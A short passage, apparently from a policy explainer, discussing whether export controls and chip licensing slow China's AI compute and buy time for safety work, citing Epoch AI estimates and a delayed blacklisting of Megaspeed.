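Evidence from China is consistent with partial controls having some effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would still leave China with less than 10%. But nobody knows what the share would have been without export controls, which have also given Chinese manufacturers a protected market.

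Licensing that misses some chips may still be well worthwhile if it delays a dangerous model by a year and governments and developers use that year to improve safety methods or negotiate an agreement. If they do nothing, the same model arrives a year later. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many.

Detection also has to lead to action in time. The training run in the example above takes 15 days. US officials were worried about unopened boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in September 2024, but the Commerce Department didn't blacklist the company until 26 months later.
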